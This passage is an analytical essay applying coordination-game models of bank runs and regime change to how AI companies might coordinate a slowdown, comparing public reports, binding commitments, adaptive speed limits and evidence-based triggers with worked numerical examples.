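With p at 10%, players wait if a late withdrawal costs less than 0.11.

The method works because the supervisor wants nobody to withdraw, and players who wait haven't withdrawn. But a developer that waits keeps racing. If an evaluator promised to announce in three months whether a slowdown was still possible, developers would have a reason to race for those three months. After a favourable announcement, they would face the same coordination problem with less time left. Basak and Zhou note that the argument doesn't extend to persuading players to take an irreversible action, such as the investment in Dasgupta's model.

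An alert could still help protect a slowdown that had already begun. Leaving the slowdown would correspond to withdrawing money, and inspectors would promise to announce by a set date whether the slowdown was beyond saving. A company tempted to leave after a worrying rumour could then wait a week for the inspectors' announcement. The inspectors would have to count departures as well as report on the danger, because departures alone can make a slowdown impossible to save.

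The condition on p is hard to meet when there are few companies. If only two have slowed and either one's departure would restart the race whatever the other does, p is zero. If five have slowed and four are enough to sustain the slowdown, one departure wouldn't end it, so a company could have more reason to wait.

### Staggered decisions and two kinds of report

Sometimes players can't choose when to decide. Basak and Zhou (2020), in *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, study a borrower whose loans fall due on different dates. On each date, a group of lenders decides whether to renew, without seeing what earlier lenders chose. Each lender has a private signal of the borrower's strength, and everyone learns whether the borrower has met its payments so far.

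If the groups are small enough, every lender renews its loan to any borrower that could survive. A borrower that has survived until the last group decides will probably also survive withdrawals by that one small group, so the last lenders renew. Lenders in the group before them know this, so they only have to consider withdrawals by their own group. The same reasoning extends back to the first group.

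The theorem also applies to a slowdown if continuing to race replaces withdrawing. The public report would then state whether the slowdown could still succeed if every developer yet to decide joined. With enough groups and reports, every developer joins whenever the slowdown would succeed with full participation. The critical resistance rises from 1 − c to 1, so the coordination failure disappears.

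In Basak and Zhou's numerical example, applied to a slowdown, c is 0.7 and developers decide in two groups. This gives five equilibria, with critical resistances from 0.34 to 1. By their formula, five groups are enough to leave only the equilibrium at 1. If private signals were five times as accurate, it would take 23 groups, because a public report reassures developers less when they have better evidence of their own.

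The result reverses if the evaluator instead regularly announces that the race is still strong enough to withstand the slowdowns so far. Slowing then plays the role that withdrawing played before, and the same theorem implies that nobody slows. Each small group knows that it probably can't stop the race by itself and expects later groups to keep racing. Someone who wanted to protect the race would therefore benefit from frequent announcements of this kind.

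A report that a slowdown can still succeed is harder to produce. A borrower's default is visible, but nothing visible marks the moment when too many AI companies have refused to slow, so the evaluator would have to know θ, which nobody observes.

Private uncertainty is also essential. Basak and Zhou show that if all the evidence is public and shows that survival is impossible if everyone withdraws, no number of reports can rule out a general run. Likewise, if it were common knowledge that the AI race won't stop by itself, everyone continuing to race would remain an equilibrium. This probably is common knowledge among AI companies.

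Another example is more encouraging for a small group of companies. Two players decide in turn whether to attack a currency, and the attack succeeds only if both take part. The second player sees what the first did. If both gain from a successful attack, the second follows the first, so the first attacks. Two leading AI companies could coordinate a slowdown in the same way, but only if the second can verify that the first has slowed and would not gain more by racing on alone.

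### When an announcement coordinates inaction

Developers also hear from parties other than evaluators. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a regime and an opposition leader who both know the regime's true strength and spend resources to influence what citizens believe about it. The regime tries to look stronger, and the opposition tries to make it look weaker. Neither spends anything when the regime is so strong or so weak that messages can't change the outcome.

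A regime on the verge of collapse also stays silent. Its gain from surviving is then close to zero, so propaganda isn't worth the effort. The opposition still gains a fixed amount from the regime's fall, so it puts the most effort into messages at that point. It also puts in more effort when citizens' private signals are more precise, and less when citizens have more to lose by attacking. By analogy, if many people call for an AI slowdown and the race's defenders stay silent, the race could be close to collapse.

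Citizens in the model make no allowance for manipulation of their signals, an assumption that Lukyanov and Makhmudova acknowledge may overstate the effect of propaganda. Suppose developers also made no allowance for it, with c = 0.4 and private errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A campaign that made every developer underestimate θ by 0.05 would then raise the critical resistance from 0.60 to 0.64. But companies that know their rivals' interests would discount much of such a campaign.

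Binding commitments influence other developers without deceiving them. Developers who make them correspond to the citizens in the model who always attack, whose number the other citizens know before deciding. If a share s of developers is certain to slow, the critical resistance is 1 − c(1 − s). With c = 0.4, a firm commitment by a quarter of developers raises it from 0.6 to 0.7. The committed developers add their own participation and make the rest more willing to join.

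Public news about resistance can have a much larger effect. In the one-shot game with c = 0.4 and the same private errors, a report might give all developers a shared belief about θ with a standard deviation of 0.25. The critical resistance is then 0.83 if that belief is centred on 0.4 and 0.30 if it is centred on 0.8. At a true resistance of 0.5, nearly every developer slows in the first case and fewer than one in a hundred in the second, although their private evidence is the same in both.

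An announcement therefore encourages a slowdown when it makes developers expect that others will join or that fewer need to join. A warning of danger can discourage one if it also leads them to expect that no government will support a slowdown and no company will go first. The employees' statement of July 2026 contained both kinds of message.

As in Shurchkov's announcement experiment, a call to slow down may have little effect as long as a joint slowdown can't sustain itself. Repeating the call too early could even teach companies to ignore it.

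### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Announcements leave the decision to developers. A regulator could instead limit how fast they may advance and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models such a limit when technology is irreversible and people learn about it both by developing it and by waiting. Learning by development is risky, while waiting delays the benefits. Restraint now preserves the option to halt later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

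Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that adaptive speed limits are robust, meaning that they work even if the regulator doesn't know how a firm learns or how much risk it likes to take. They also prove that no other robust policy is time-consistent. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator still wants to follow it at later dates. A regulator that announced a rigid rule today might have good reason to abandon it next year, and firms could foresee that.

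A simple rule of my own, which is not a proven result, illustrates how such a limit might respond to evidence. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 5% chance of crossing a dangerous level before the next review. If the remaining capability scale contains a dangerous level with probability p, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, developers may cover a share 0.05/p of the scale before the review.

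| Probability that danger lies ahead | Share of the remaining scale allowed before the next review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 60% | 8% |

A fixed date for a slowdown is simple to enforce and hard to dispute, but it doesn't respond to evidence. Developers may reach the dangerous level before the date or slow down unnecessarily after it. A single trigger responds to evidence, but only once. If the trigger is a probability of 50%, developers are allowed to race at full speed at 49% and must stop at 51%, so a small measurement error can determine whether they have to stop. Under the limit in the table, the same error changes the permitted speed only slightly.

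A legal speed limit would also solve part of the coordination problem, because it would bind all the companies it covered at the same time. Companies outside the regulator's jurisdiction could still advance, which would make a tight limit harder to defend. Without a regulator, companies would have to agree on a limit themselves, and each would again have to trust the others to keep to it.

### Three quarterly reviews

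The following example compares three rules for acting on noisy evidence. Developers hold three quarterly reviews, each of which produces one shared test result. They initially believe there is a 30% chance that acceleration is real. Each result has an 80% chance of being alarming if acceleration is real and a 20% chance if it isn't.

The window for a useful slowdown is open at the first review. If acceleration is real and developers keep racing, the window has a 20% chance of closing before the second review and, if it is still open then, a 20% chance of closing before the third. A full slowdown that begins after the third review is always too late.

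One alarming result raises the probability of real acceleration from 30% to 63%, two in a row raise it to 87%, and three raise it to 96%. Developers could respond in one of these ways:

- Wait for near-certainty, and slow fully only when the probability reaches 95%. This takes three alarming results out of three.
- Fix a trigger in advance, and slow fully after any two alarming results.
- Take a small step after one alarming result, such as delaying the largest training run, and slow fully after a second. Suppose the small step halves the chance that the window closes in the following quarter, to 10%.

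The first three columns of percentages apply if acceleration is real, and the column of false alarms applies if it isn't.

| Rule | Full slowdown in time | Full slowdown too late | No full slowdown | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certainty | 33% | 18% | 49% | 0.8% |
| Two-result trigger | 68% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| Growing steps | 77% | 12% | 10% | 10% full, 38% small step only |

Waiting for near-certainty almost eliminates false alarms but misses the window in two out of three cases of real acceleration. In half of all such cases, at least one of the three results is falsely reassuring. Even when all three are alarming, the window has closed by the third review 36% of the time.

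Growing steps produce many more false alarms, but most of them are small. To compare the rules, suppose that missing the window counts as a loss of 5, an unnecessary full slowdown as 1, and an unnecessary small step as 0.2. The average loss is then 1.01 for near-certainty, 0.56 for the trigger and 0.48 for growing steps. Slowing fully at the first review, whatever the result, gives an average loss of 0.70. A fixed date at the third review gives 1.24, because developers often slow down unnecessarily and sometimes slow down too late.

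These rankings depend on the numbers. If the loss from missing the window were more than about 8, slowing fully at the first review would be the best of these options, for the same reason that the waiting inequality favours action when the possible loss is large. Growing steps beat the trigger only if the small step cuts the quarterly chance of closure to about 15% or less. A delay that leaves research running at nearly full speed might not do that, and companies would then bear the losses from more false alarms without gaining any time. But a small step is easier to reverse, so companies might accept it on weaker evidence.

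The example also assumes that everyone sees the same results. Suppose instead that three companies run independent tests, and each is ready to slow after two alarming results of its own. If all three must be ready, the slowdown begins in time in only 50% of cases where acceleration is real. If any two are enough, it begins in time in 73% of those cases, and false alarms fall to 3%. Requiring two of the three works in time more often and causes fewer false alarms than relying on one shared test, because it draws on more evidence without letting one company's misleading results block the slowdown.

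This calculation leaves out each company's uncertainty about what its rivals will do. A company that has reached its trigger may still refuse to slow if it thinks its rivals haven't reached theirs. Announcing the rule in advance helps only if each company believes the others will follow it, even when that means losing their lead.

### How triggers and dates can backfire

Companies can manipulate the measure that a trigger depends on. A company that wants to keep racing could do its most automated research with tools that the test doesn't cover, or run the test on an older model. If this lowered the chance of an alarming result from 80% to 60% when acceleration is real, the two-result trigger would start a slowdown in time in 47% of cases, down from 68%. A lagging company might instead exaggerate the danger to stop the leader. If that doubled the chance of an alarming result to 40% when acceleration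 isn't real, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 10% to 35%.

A company can also respond to the trigger without manipulating the measure, by doing more of its dangerous work before the review. Suppose companies rush their largest training runs into the first quarter, which raises the chance that the window closes in that quarter from 20% to 30%. The trigger would then work in time in 59% of cases. Outside evaluators could limit manipulation by choosing the tests themselves, but they couldn't easily stop companies from rushing to finish work that the rules still allowed.

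Shared dates make it easier for companies to act together, but they give each company a reason to do nothing before then. The supervisor in Basak and Zhou's model uses this effect to prevent withdrawals. In the three-review example, if strong evidence arrives one month after a review, companies have to wait two months for the next one. If the chance of closure is constant within the quarter, the window has a 14% chance of closing during those two months. An agreement could allow emergency reviews, but companies would then have to agree on what counts as an emergency.

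A shared date can also let companies abandon a slowdown together. Koh and colleagues rely on players reconsidering at different times, which lets the designer respond as soon as the first few change course. If everyone can switch at once, a promise to publish information later can't rule out a simultaneous return to racing. Staggered reviews would avoid this but leave the companies that went first exposed while their rivals were still deciding.

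Regular reports can also hurt supporters of a slowdown because some will be wrongly reassuring. In the example, when acceleration is real, the first result is still calm one time in five. A calm first result lowers the shared probability from 30% to about 10%, and the next two results must both be alarming to raise it to 63%. By then, there is a 36% chance that the window has closed. After a calm report, each company may also conclude that its rivals have lost interest, which can end support for slowing even at a company whose private evidence remains alarming.

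An evaluator couldn't solve this by publishing only alarming results, because companies would soon learn to treat a missing report as a reassuring one. In *Informational Puts*, silence is harmless because the decision to publish depends on how many players are cooperating, not on what the evaluator has found. A real evaluator would have to convince companies that its silence didn't depend on its findings either, even though they would know it wanted them to slow down.
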